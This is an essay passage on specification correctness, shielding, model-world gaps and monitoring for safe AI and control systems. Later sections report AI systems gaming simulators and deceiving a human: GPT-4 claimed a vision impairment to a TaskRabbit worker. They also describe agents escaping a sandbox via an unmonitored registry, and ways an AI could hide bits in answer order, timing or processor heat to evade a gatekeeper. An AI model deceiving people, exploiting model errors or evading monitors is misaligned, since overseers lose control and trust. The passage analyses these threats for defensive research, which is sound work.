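The same commenter, who favours programs that carry proofs, raised a similar problem for software. Engineers can prove that a program never overflows its memory, or never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. With more work, they could prove that it does exactly what its owner wants. But suppose the program must not trigger an unknown bug in an old MySQL database server somewhere on the internet. Each request may be harmless by itself, and only a particular sequence triggers the bug. To state the requirement, engineers would need a description of that server, including its bug, and of every other system the program might reach. They could instead forbid the program to affect anything, but that would make it useless.

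ARIA's May 2026 thesis suggests one way to avoid that extreme. A specification could limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what it would have been if the system had done nothing. Only crashes that the program makes more likely would then count as violations. Calculating that probability still requires a model of the server.

Omohundro would rather secure the infrastructure, for example by proving that no sequence of requests can make the server write outside its memory. This answers the commenter only for servers whose owners prove this, and the old server remains exposed. The objection therefore holds against a promise to harm nothing anywhere, but not against promises about specific systems.

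### What defenders would specify instead

Ammann argues more broadly that nobody has to formalize human values. Engineers can list the states a particular system must not enter, as they already do for shields. For a power grid, these might be overheated lines and frequencies outside a set range. This approach suits fields where people agree on which measurements indicate danger.

She also points out that black-box Simplex requires the advanced controller only to keep the system recoverable. That is easier to verify, but someone must still define the safe state the system recovers to. For example, aircraft flying in separate circles forever satisfy a separation rule, but real aircraft run out of fuel.

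A third answer is to have AI search for surprising consequences of a draft specification and show them to people. Lahiri reports a small trial of this with TiCoder, a tool that looks for inputs on which candidate programs give different outputs. If a user wants a program that finds the shared elements of two lists, TiCoder might show them [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] and ask whether the output should be [2, 2]. Answering no makes clear that the result shouldn't contain duplicates. In the trial, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with the tool, compared with 40% without it.

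*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) extends this to temporal logic. The user labels example runs as acceptable or not, and each label eliminates every candidate formula that would classify the run differently, even when there are millions of candidates. In *CEDAR* (2026), four to eight human corrections were enough to teach a system each of three Minecraft rules, such as "sleep at night". But one of the paper's authors supplied all the corrections, and according to the paper, a wrong correction can teach the wrong rule. These methods also depend on the candidates they start with. If every candidate rule for the circling aircraft ignores fuel, no two of them will differ on it, so the user will never be asked about it.

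Finally, Ammann argues that outsiders can read a formal specification, criticize it and propose changes. It is less clear how the written principles that developers use to train language models affect the models' behaviour. The value of outside review depends on whether readers notice mistakes.

### How well people read and write specifications

In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues asked students and researchers to translate short statements between English and LTL. All the participants had some earlier exposure to LTL. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

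| Group | English to LTL | LTL to English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students (2021) | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers (2021) | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students (2022) | 47% | 24% |

The most common error in writing LTL was leaving out an "always", as in the cliff example. The statements were one sentence long and were about things like three coloured lights. A real specification has many such rules, although the people who write it also have more time and better tools.

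A reviewer must be able to judge whether a formula achieves its purpose, as well as read it correctly. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with 62 people and a simulated game of capture the flag. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that can state numerical limits. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed a given rule would win the game, and if not, whether the rule allowed losing plans or no plan at all. They were right 45% of the time. They tended to approve rules, so they did well on valid ones and were usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Rewriting the formulas in structured English or as decision trees made no significant difference.

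Most of these participants knew little about formal methods, so 45% is a poor estimate for professional reviewers. Familiarity with formal methods improved accuracy only modestly, and participants who had it were particularly prone to overconfidence. The bias toward approval is more worrying than the 45% average, because a safety review is meant to catch rules that permit failure. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that claimed people could readily interpret formal specifications, and found that none had tested this on anyone but its own authors.

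### How well language models translate requirements

Language models could write much of the formal specification. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models translate 15 requirements from real software documents and judged the resulting 450 formulas by hand. They concluded that such models are becoming viable assistants for partly automated formalization.

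*Natural Synthesis* set a harder test, with 57 hardware designs that its authors had described in plain English. Gemini 3.1 Pro translated each description into a formal specification, which a tool compared with one written by hand. These are averages over three runs:

| Result of the translation | Designs out of 57 |
|---|---|
| Proved equivalent to the handwritten specification | 9.3 |
| Proved different from it | 8.7 |
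| Comparison ran out of time | 26.3 |
| Invalid syntax after three attempts | 12.7 |

The model's specification can differ from the handwritten one without being wrong, because the English can be ambiguous. The circuits turned out better than the translations. When the model wrote a formal specification first and built the circuit from that, 30 of the 57 circuits provably met the handwritten specification, compared with about 32 when it built them directly from the English.

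But of the roughly 34 circuits from the first route that met the model's own specification, only about 26 also provably met the handwritten one. The rest, nearly a quarter, had no proof of the property people intended. An engineer with only the model's specification would still have seen a successful proof for each of these.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested for this kind of error. Models were given a plain-language requirement and a C program that might contain a mistake, and had to write a formal specification. A faithful specification should make verification of a faulty program fail. GPT-5.5 wrote a demonstrably faithful one for 235 of 903 faulty programs (26%). Another 303 of its specifications were hard to classify, and some of those may have been faithful. In 33 cases the faulty program passed verification.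 Six of those specifications were too weak to expose the fault, and the other 27 described the program's wrong behaviour as if it were the requirement.

Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning. Extended reasoning greatly improves results on synthesis problems, so current models can probably do better. The 27 copied errors are still a good reason to write the specification before anyone, human or AI, has seen the program.

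### Where trust ends up

As proofs become easier to produce, the specification matters more, because a proof checker can't confirm that the theorem is the right one. In its thesis, ARIA therefore expects that "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people have to audit. If AI agents verify a hundred times as much software, people will have many more specifications to review. ARIA is funding tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

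ARIA is also funding work on whose preferences a specification should reflect. The people affected by a power grid or a medical device may disagree about how much risk to allow, and ARIA wants methods for them to deliberate and bargain over the limit. These methods could produce a legitimate number for the specification, even where no expert can call it correct.

Researchers could test whether reviewers can handle this task by planting errors in realistic specifications and counting how many the reviewers catch. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) includes a very small test of this kind, run to prepare for a different experiment. Three people reviewed a software specification written in ordinary language, without knowing that it contained three planted errors. All three reviewers noticed the ethical problem, a surveillance scheme. Only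 the one programmer spotted the security flaw, and nobody fully identified the logical contradiction.

A decisive study would plant errors in specifications for real controllers and give them to reviewers who approve such systems for a living, with the best AI tools available. The errors should include dropped operators, missing hazards and assumptions that hide a danger. Reviewers would need high catch rates. If a specification has 20 errors and a reviewer catches each with probability 95%, the chance of catching all of them is only 36%. Two independent reviewers would raise that chance to 95%, but reviewers who share a misconception will miss the same errors, so the study should also count the errors that whole teams miss.

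If teams caught nearly everything, including hazards the specification never mentioned, the defenders would have a strong case in any field where experts agree on what counts as harm. If the teams caught wrong formulas but overlooked missing hazards, formal requirements would reliably protect only against dangers someone had thought to list.

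## Does the guarantee survive the gap between model and world?

Even a complete list of dangers protects people only if the model correctly predicts which actions lead to those dangers. The model has to relate to the real system in a particular way, but it doesn't have to be exact.

### What an abstraction has to get right

An abstraction groups many real states into one cell. Let $x$ be the real state, $Q(x)$ the cell that contains it, $u$ an action and $w$ a disturbance such as wind. Let $f(x,u,w)$ be the real state that follows, and $F(Q(x),u)$ the set of cells that the model lists as possible results. A guarantee proved in the model carries over to the real system if, for every $x$, $u$ and $w$,

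$Q(f(x,u,w)) \in F(Q(x),u)$

Every real transition has a counterpart in the model. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) calls this a feedback refinement relation and adds that every action in the model must also be available in reality. For example, the model of an aircraft that can't hover must not include hovering as an action. Engineers must also mark a whole cell as unsafe if any point in it is unsafe.

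The shield permits an action only if every cell the model lists as a possible outcome is in the winning region. The real next state is in one of those cells, so the real system stays in that region too.

An older relation, alternating simulation, also lets engineers turn any controller for the abstraction into one for the real system, according to *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control* (2024). But *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (2015) shows that the resulting controller may need the exact state of the real system. With feedback refinement, it needs only the cell containing that state, which is all that many sensors can supply.

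### The price of coarse cells

Suppose a car drives toward a wall at 3, 2, 1 or 0 metres per turn. Braking lowers its speed by 1 before it moves. A car that starts braking at speed 3, 4 metres from the wall, moves to 2 metres from the wall, then to 1, and stops there. If it started braking at 3 metres, it would hit the wall. With an exact model, the winning region at speed 3 therefore starts at 4 metres.

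Suppose the model groups distances into cells 4 metres wide: 1–4, 5–8, 9–12 and 13–16. A car in cell 5–8 that brakes from speed 3 moves 2 metres, to somewhere between 3 and 6, so the model must list both 1–4 and 5–8 as possible results. A car in cell 1–4 at speed 2 might be 1 metre from the wall, so it might crash even if it brakes. The model therefore contains a run in which a car brakes from cell 5–8 and crashes.

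No real car can do this, since even a car that starts at 5 metres stops at 2. Each step of the run is possible for some car in the cell, but no single car could take both steps. Wider cells add more of these impossible runs, and the winning region shrinks:

| Cell width (metres) | Cells on a 16-metre road | Shortest safe distance at speed 2 | Shortest safe distance at speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2 | 4 |
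| 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| 8 | 2 | 9 | none |

All four shields keep the car from hitting the wall, but the last one never lets it reach speed 3 on this road. Corsi and colleagues call their grid-based method sound but incomplete, because it may fail to find a controller even when one exists. Finer cells restore some freedom but make the model larger. They add that some loss is unavoidable, because the general problem of controlling nonlinear systems to meet temporal-logic requirements is undecidable.

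The extra behaviours can also accumulate over time. One way to verify a neural-network controller is to compute every state that it and its environment could reach. In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch notes that over-approximation limits such guarantees to seconds in practice, so they cover little of a flight lasting several hours. Mitsch instead proposes describing the network by simple rules about its outputs and using a theorem prover, whose proofs need no time limit.

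### When the dynamics are wrong

A model that is sound for a dry road may be unsound for an icy one. Suppose braking on ice sometimes fails to slow the car. At 4 metres and speed 3, one failure leaves the car 1 metre from the wall and still at speed 3, so the exact model's limit is no longer safe. The shield with 4-metre cells keeps a car at speed 3 at least 9 metres from the wall. If the car keeps braking, it survives one failure, but two in a row can make it crash. Engineers can't rely on this margin, because it is a side effect of the cell width and wasn't calculated to allow for ice.

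If they don't know how often braking fails, they can estimate it from data. But a shield that treats the estimate as exact may allow too much risk. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore learn a range for each probability instead of a single number. Their method has four steps:

1. A program tries every action in every state of a simulator many times and counts the outcomes.
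2. For each outcome, it computes a range of probabilities that fit the counts. The ranges are wide enough that, with a stated confidence such as 95%, they all contain the true values.
3. It computes $\beta(s)$, the lowest risk of a violation that a policy can achieve from state $s$ if an adversary picks the worst probabilities within the ranges.
4. As the system runs, the shield carries a violation budget $q$ from step to step, like the risk budget of earlier probabilistic shields, with $q'(s')$ as the budget for the next state $s'$.

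If $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of probability distributions that fit the ranges for action $a$ in state $s$, the budgets must satisfy

$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \ \sum_{s'} P(s')\, q'(s') \ \le\ q \quad \text{and} \quad q'(s') \ge \beta(s')$

The adversary's worst case takes the place of the known probabilities in the earlier rule.

For example, suppose the policy starts with a budget of 5% and is about to overtake. The chance that overtaking causes a crash, estimated from the data, is 2%, with a range of 1% to 3%. The robust shield uses 3%, so after a safe overtaking manoeuvre the remaining budget is at most $0.02/0.97$, or about 2.1%. A shield that used the 2% estimate would leave about 3.1%. If the true figure is 3% and the policy uses up that 3.1%, its total risk is about 6%, which exceeds the 5% limit.

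Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the ranges contain the true probabilities, every policy that obeys the shield stays within the limit. They also prove that the shield allows every policy that would be safe against the adversary, so it is no stricter than the ranges require.

The experiments covered two versions each of three simulated tasks: managing a video buffer, crossing a 15-by-15 grid with bombs, and playing Pacman. They used between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state, with the overall confidence set at 95%. In Pacman, the safety model leaves out the coins, which can be arranged in up to $2^{28}$ ways, and includes only the positions and directions of Pacman and the ghost, which gives 4,624 states. The probability that the ghost catches Pacman must be at most 5%, or at most 50% in a slippery version where one move in ten goes wrong.

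The robust shields met the required safety level in every task. Shields built from single estimates of the probabilities often earned high rewards but frequently violated the safety limit with small or moderate samples, notably in Pacman. The robust shields were overcautious when data were scarce, and in slippery Pacman the smallest samples gave probability ranges so wide that no shield could meet the limit. With more data, the robust shields' rewards approached those of a shield built from the true probabilities.

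The single-estimate shields' failures are more informative than the robust shields' results, because each safety measurement used only 15 episodes. A policy with a 10% risk of violation per episode has a 21% chance of completing 15 episodes without one. For the robust shields, the proof is therefore stronger evidence than the measurements. But the proof covers only the environment that supplied the samples. If engineers sample a simulator that omits ice, they get narrow, high-confidence ranges that apply only to conditions without ice.

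Collecting data from the real system avoids that problem, but someone has to keep the system safe in the meantime. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a shield that is updated as the agent explores. A very cautious shield may block the actions that would provide the data needed to relax it. For example, if an action's risk is known only to be between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, so the data that would narrow the range may never be collected. An optimistic shield uses the 10% figure and allows the action, which produces data but gives up the guarantee.

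### How much data a guarantee needs

Hoeffding's inequality shows how many independent trials $n$ are enough to estimate one probability to within $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$:

$n \ \ge\ \dfrac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, this is about 73,000 trials. The confidence must be this high because a model contains many probabilities. If it has 50,000, a one-in-a-million chance of error in each gives up to a 5% chance that at least one is wrong. If each of the 4,624 Pacman states had four actions, testing every action 73,000 times in every state would take about 1.3 billion trials.

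Raising confidence by lowering $\delta$ to one in a billion requires only about 50% more trials. Increasing precision requires many more: estimating the probability to within 0.001 takes a hundred times the original number, or about 7.3 million.

Rare failures are even harder to test for. If a failure has probability $p$ in each trial, the chance of seeing none in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below one in a million, $n$ must be large enough that this chance is at most 0.05 when $p = 10^{-6}$, which takes about three million trials without a failure. Commercial aviation's standard of one failure in a billion flight hours would require about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340 years with a thousand aircraft flying day and night. Engineers therefore can't establish such a low rate by testing alone, and have to combine component tests with arguments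 about how the components fail.

No number of trials proves that an event is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that engineers already know which transitions can happen, or that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. With a minimum of 1%, a few hundred trials would probably reveal every outcome. Trials can't confirm the minimum, though, and catastrophic failures are likely to be rarer than any minimum high enough to make testing practical.

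### When the perception is wrong

A better model of the brakes won't help if a camera system classifies a parked lorry as open road, but designers can make the shield allow for such errors. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) have the vision network output a set of possible states instead of its single best guess. They construct these sets using conformal prediction, so that they contain the true state with a given probability, such as 95%. The shield permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

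The test used a simulated robot that stands in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.5% generally reduced how often the robot left the taxiway or turned too far. But it also enlarged the sets of possible states, so the robot more often got stuck because no action was safe in every state in the set.

Conformal prediction assumes that the images used to calibrate it resemble those the aircraft's camera will capture in flight. The shield can break this assumption, because blocking some actions changes where the aircraft goes and so what the camera captures. Scarbro and colleagues leave to future work a guarantee that covers a whole run under imperfect perception.

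*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) avoids this difficulty by measuring how often the network gives each answer in each true state. Those rates don't depend on the route. The shield combines ranges for these rates with the history of the run to bound the probability that the system is in each state.

In their worked example there are two states, which could be "clear" and "blocked". The shield starts with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6 that the way is clear. The network then gives an answer that has probability 0.7 to 0.9 if the way is clear and 0.2 to 0.4 if it is blocked. By Bayes' rule, the lowest new probability of "clear" is

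$\dfrac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.54$

and the highest is about 0.87. If going forward is safe only when the way is clear, a shield that requires a probability of at least 0.5 permits it, and one that requires 0.6 does not.

The table compares shields that use ranges with shields that use single estimates. Each row gives the setting with the fewest failures across 200 simulated runs.

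| Task | Shield | Failed | Got stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, 20 steps | Single estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Taxiing, 20 steps | Ranges | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Obstacle course, 25 steps | Single estimates | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Obstacle course, 25 steps | Ranges | 6% | 80% | 14% |

The model of motion was exact in these tests, and the underlying shield would have prevented every failure if perception had been perfect, so all the failures came from perception. An older method, which tracks every state the system might be in and ignores probabilities, found no safe action at the start of the taxiing task. On the obstacle course, the ranges prevented most of the remaining failures, but mainly by stopping the robot.

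The formal bound is weaker than these results. If every permitted action is safe with probability at least 0.95, the guarantee for 20 steps is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. A 95% guarantee over 20 steps would require each action to be safe with probability of about 99.7%. The ranges also describe only the conditions shown in the labelled images, so images from clear days provide no guarantee in fog.

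### When the model leaves something out

Better estimates and better cameras don't change which states the model includes. The model of the braking car contains only distance, speed and a wall, so if a pedestrian steps onto the road, the car may obey every rule in the model and still hit them.

Such omissions come in two kinds, one much easier for engineers to notice than the other. Ice is a missing cause of a harm the model includes. It makes the car slow down less than predicted, which engineers can detect by measuring its speed. The pedestrian is a harm the model leaves out entirely. The car's speed and distance from the wall still match the predictions, so measuring them will not reveal the problem, however many trials the engineers run.

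Designers can guard against hazards they know a robot might not see. Corsi and colleagues' robot treats everything beyond its sensors' range as unsafe, so it can't collide with a wall it hasn't detected. This works because the model already includes walls and only their locations are unknown. It doesn't protect against a kind of hazard that the model leaves out.

### Can a model be accurate without being exact?

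Ammann responds to these gaps by arguing that a model must be accurate to support a guarantee, but need not be exact. In her example, a model specifies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. She would also use imprecise probability, which allows for a set of probability distributions when the evidence doesn't single one out. Robust shielding is a small working example, in which the adversary chooses a distribution from the set.

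She also thinks that engineers can often model a system without including every underlying detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in simulation, where the hardest part was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. A model with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. That model has no certified error bound, so Ammann suggests a monitor that compares it with real data and switches to a backup controller if the two don't match.

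The table-tennis robot is better evidence that models can be useful than that they can be sound. If its springs are modeled slightly wrong, it may lose a point, which does no harm. A proof about a surgical robot would need a limit on how wrong the model could be.

The sceptics' objection remains that a sound model of an open domain has to permit almost anything. Suppose a delivery robot's next action could go wrong in 1,000 independent ways, and testers have run 3,000 trials for each without a failure. At 95% confidence, each could still have a probability of up to 0.1%. A worst-case model must assume 0.1% for every one, which gives a total risk of 63%. A shield with a 5% limit would therefore block the action even though it has never failed in testing. Getting the total below 5% would take about 60,000 failure-free trials for each hazard, and more to have 95% confidence in all 1,000 estimates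 together. The calculation also assumes that someone has listed every hazard.

Ammann's defence is convincing for systems such as power grids, where many of the limits come from physical laws, so engineers don't have to learn each one from trials. The objection is stronger on a city street, or anywhere else that harm depends on what particular people do. Ammann largely accepts this, since she excludes problems that depend on individual people's actions unless those actions average out over large numbers.

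### What a monitor can catch

Her defence relies heavily on monitoring, and researchers have good tools for it. ModelPlex, a method that Mitsch describes, turns a formal model into a monitor and proves that the monitor's checks match the assumptions of the safety proof. Most of the hard computation happens in advance, so the checks take little computing power while the system runs.

On the icy road, such a monitor detects within one turn that braking has failed, because the model predicts speed 2 and the car is still at speed 3. If the car tried to brake 4 metres from the wall, it is 1 metre away when the alarm comes and can no longer stop. If it tried at 7 metres, it is 4 metres away and can still stop, unless braking fails again. For the alarm to be useful, the shield therefore has to keep a car at speed 3 at least 7 metres from the wall instead of 4. But 7 metres is enough only if braking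 fails no more than once, so the backup needs a model of how the first model can go wrong.

Errors in probabilities take longer to detect because no single event contradicts them. Suppose the model gives a part a 1% chance of failing each time the system uses it, but the true figure is 2%. On average, it takes about 770 uses before the evidence favours the true figure by 20 to 1. By then the part has failed about 15 times, which is acceptable for a door sensor but not for a reactor valve.

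The monitor misses some errors. If it relies on the same camera as the shield, both miss a lorry misclassified as open road, so engineers need a second sensor that fails for different reasons. A monitor that checks only speed and distance also has nothing to compare when a pedestrian appears.

Mitsch proposes an earlier warning, based on how close the system comes to danger. Engineers would record the usual safety margins in simulation and compare them with those in operation. If a car that normally stops 3 metres from obstacles starts stopping at 2, something has probably changed, even though no rule has been broken. Mitsch presents this as a research challenge. It would work best for gradual changes such as worn brakes, because a sudden failure gives no trend to detect. A policy that seeks out errors in the model could also reach such an error before the margins changed.

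### Field records

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists two of these problems as open questions: how to obtain a reliable world model and how to maintain guarantees in a changing world. Simulations can't answer either question, because the researchers who write the simulator decide what it contains. The safety controller for ACAS X, for example, eliminated near collisions only in simulations that met its assumptions.

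The best evidence would be records of shielded systems in ordinary service, compared with a bound the operator published beforehand. If a warehouse operator states that at most 1% of its robots' trips will violate the specification, about 300 trips without a violation would support the claim at 95% confidence. If 1,000 trips produced 20 violations, the claim would almost certainly be false, since the chance of 20 or more violations at a true rate of 1% is less than 0.5%.

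The operator should also investigate the cause of each violation and record whether the monitor raised an alarm in time. Violations caused by wrong probabilities would require more data, while those caused by misread sensors would require better perception. The operator should also record accidents that break no written rule, because they are the only sign that the rules omit a harm. Since a robot that never leaves its charging station would meet any bound, the record should include how often the shield stopped the robots.

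If operators in several industries kept within their bounds for years while their systems did useful work, Ammann's defence would be well supported in those industries. Tighter ranges and finer grids would do little to reduce harm if most of it came from things the models had left out.

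## Does a more capable policy weaken the bound?

Field records cover a shield together with the policy that was running behind it. If the operator later installs a more capable policy, the records may no longer apply, though the safety proof still does because it covers every policy.

Inside the model, making a policy more capable does not make it less safe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a learner converges to the best safe policy if its filter stops every violation and blocks no more than it must. Outside the model, the risk depends on which permitted actions the policy chooses, and a more capable policy may choose different ones.

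### One shield, four policies

The shield for the robot on the cliff assumes gusts of 0 or 1 step. Suppose the real wind is calm 99% of the time and pushes the robot 2 steps the other 1%. The shield still permits "stay" at position 2, where a real gust pushes the robot over the edge. A robot that holds at position 2 falls within 100 turns with probability

$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$

For a robot that starts at position 4 and always steps away, which falls only if three gusts come almost in succession, the risk is about one in ten thousand. Two other policies fall in between:

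| Policy | Risk in the shield's model | Real risk over 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Starts at 4, always steps away | 0 | 0.01% |
| Holds at 3, steps back there after a gust | 0 | 1% |
| Starts at 4, picks permitted moves at random | 0 | 22% |
| Holds at 2 | 0 | 63% |

Suppose the robot earns more reward the closer it stays to the edge. Before training, it picks permitted moves at random and has a 22% risk. Training teaches it to stay at position 2, the closest the shield allows, and the risk nearly triples although the shield hasn't changed.

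The shield still limits the risk to 63% for any policy, because it never leaves the robot below position 2 before the wind acts, so every fall takes a gust. Better training moves the actual risk up to that limit without raising the limit itself. This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't help engineers who have never heard of the strong gusts and so can't calculate the 63%. If they tested the most cautious policy in 1,000 runs of 100 turns, they would probably see no falls, and could conclude with 95% confidence that its risk was below 0.3%. They would be right, but the risk of the policy that holds at position 2 is about 200 times that figure.

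As Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers needn't repeat the verification when they change the controller, but the test results don't automatically carry over. An error rate for the model applies to a new policy only if it holds for the worst permitted action in the worst permitted state, not just on average over the states and actions typical of the old policy. The robust shields of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues come closest to meeting this condition, though only for the environment that supplied their samples.

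More capability can also make the robot safer. If it trained on the real cliff and lost enough reward for each fall, better learning would move it back from position 2. The danger comes from capable policies whose reward favours the places where the model is wrong.

### How training finds a model's errors

A policy can get around its shield without intending to. Training reinforces behaviour that earns more reward, whether the reward comes from skill or from a mistake in the model. Suppose one permitted plan in 1,000 earns extra reward because of such a mistake. A learner that tries 10 plans at random has a 1% chance of finding one, while one that tries 3,000 has a 95% chance. The learner then keeps the plan because it scores better than the others.

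*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of AI systems finding solutions that surprised their developers. In one, two teams played hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable boxes and ramps. The seekers learned to climb on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let them push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders found they could push a ramp through the wall by moving it into a corner at the right angle.

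In another case, researchers trained a controller inside a neural network that imitated the video game Doom. The controller learned to move in ways that stopped the imitation monsters from shooting, and even made half-formed fireballs disappear. This worked only because the network imitated the game inaccurately. A third group wanted learners to command armies in StarCraft II. The learners' scores rose, which pleased the group, but the learners were running out of the area they controlled, and the game's own fairly competent AI then took over and fought for them.

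All of these policies exploited training simulators, and none had a shield. But engineers may derive a shield's model from the same simulator they use to train the policy. If that simulator has no strong gusts, training doesn't penalize the robot for holding at position 2, and the shield doesn't stop the robot from holding there.

An experiment with shields gives weak evidence of the same effect. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* compares shields built from estimated probabilities with an "oracle" shield. The two led to about the same number of violations in most environments. In an aircraft environment, though, the learner behind the estimated shield earned slightly more reward than the one behind the oracle shield by taking slightly more risk.

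*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if some policy does better than another in the model but worse in reality. It shows that if policies can vary continuously, for example in how often they choose each action, every imperfect model is exploitable, except in trivial cases or where its errors never change the ranking of policies. This holds even among near-optimal policies, so good training doesn't avoid the problem.

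Some of these reversals are too small to matter, and the same paper calculates how far ahead a planner can look before large ones become possible. Let $\delta$ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for what follows any action, and let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. Model and reality can't disagree about two policies by more than one full step's reward each as long as the planning horizon is at most

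$H = 1 + \dfrac{1}{\sqrt{\delta}}$

That is 11 steps with an error of 1% and 101 steps with an error of 0.01%, so a model that is a hundred times as accurate is safe for only about nine times as long. The theorem concerns reward rankings, so it doesn't invalidate a shield whose model permits everything that can really happen. It is more of a problem for probabilistic shields, which use the model to compare risks. It also doesn't establish how likely a given learner is to find a reversal.

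One possible remedy is to find and correct the simulator errors that a strong policy would otherwise exploit. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats simulator training as a game. One player improves the simulator, and the other looks for the policy whose simulated score differs most from its real one.

### Effects that the model leaves out

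More accurate probabilities don't help if the model omits the route by which an action does harm. Suppose an AI that runs a warehouse can send status reports, and the shield's model includes whether the AI sent a report but not what the report said. The shield then treats every wording as the same permitted action, including one that persuades the manager to loosen the shield. If such reports lead to faster work and more reward, training can favour them even if the AI has no plan to manipulate anyone.

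Dharna and colleagues' collection has examples of both physical and human channels. In 2002, two researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without the capacitors it normally needs. The search instead produced a radio receiver that used the tracks on the circuit board as an antenna to pick up signals from nearby computers. No model of the board alone would have included those signals.

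The human case comes from a safety test of GPT-4. The model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it contacted a worker on the website TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Dharna and colleagues warn against reading the case as spontaneous behaviour, because researchers had suggested hiring someone and typed in the messages. But the model came up with the lie itself, and a shield that checked only whether GPT-4 was allowed to send messages would not have blocked it.

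In July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, point out that the monitor didn't cover the package registry, the one component with limited internet access, and that the agents left through it. The protective layer must also run somewhere the agent can't alter it, or the agent could open such a path itself.

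### Answers that leave no choice

Designers can narrow these channels by giving the AI fewer choices. In the storm example, the certificate is valid for all of the roughly $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ orders in which the crew could inspect the 20 substations. An AI that picks the order could therefore hide about 61 bits in it, enough for a seven-character message, and the schedule would still pass every check.

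Ammann's requirement of a proof that the answer is the only correct one removes this choice. The AI can either give that answer or decline, so it conveys at most one bit. *gatekeeper variation*, an earlier online proposal, describes how this could work:

1. The gatekeeper receives a problem with a proof that it has at most one solution and that a computer can check a solution quickly.
2. It verifies this proof and passes the problem to the AI.
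3. If the AI answers, the gatekeeper checks the answer.
4. After exactly one hour, it releases the answer or reports that there is none, so the AI can't send a signal through its timing.

Factoring a number into primes is a suitable task if the AI has to list the factors in ascending order, and so is a sudoku with a single solution. A theorem usually has many proofs, but the gatekeeper could check one and release only the verdict that the theorem is true. Programs, engineering designs, repair schedules and written advice usually have many correct versions. Designers could ask for the first correct one in alphabetical order, but somebody would have to prove that every earlier candidate is wrong, which may be far harder than checking one answer. Ammann would accept a looser limit where necessary. If there were 1,000 acceptable answers, the choice among them would convey about 10 bits.

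The limit applies to each question, so an AI that receives 1,000 questions could convey 1,000 bits by choosing which to answer. A unique answer can also be harmful, since the prime factors of a number can be used to break an encryption key. In the discussion of *gatekeeper variation*, one commenter objected that general intelligence is most useful for ambiguous problems, which the scheme excludes. Another suggested that an AI could signal by changing the temperature of its processor, which would affect how the air conditioning runs.

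Requiring uniqueness would also leave a shielded policy with no choices to make, so the requirement suits an AI that answers well-defined questions much better than one that steers a robot.

### The argument from undecidability

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue that no external check could contain a sufficiently capable AI. They base this on the halting problem, which Turing showed no algorithm can solve for every program.

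Suppose a checker could always determine correctly whether a program would harm people. For any program $T$ and input $I$, we could write a new program that first runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when $T$ halts on $I$, so the checker would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, and conclude that no algorithm can contain it in every case.

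The proof is correct, but it concerns a checker that must give the right verdict on every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replies that engineers need to verify only particular programs and, as Omohundro also argues, can design those programs to be verifiable. They could also build an AI not to run arbitrary programs. More simply, a gatekeeper can reject whatever it can't verify.

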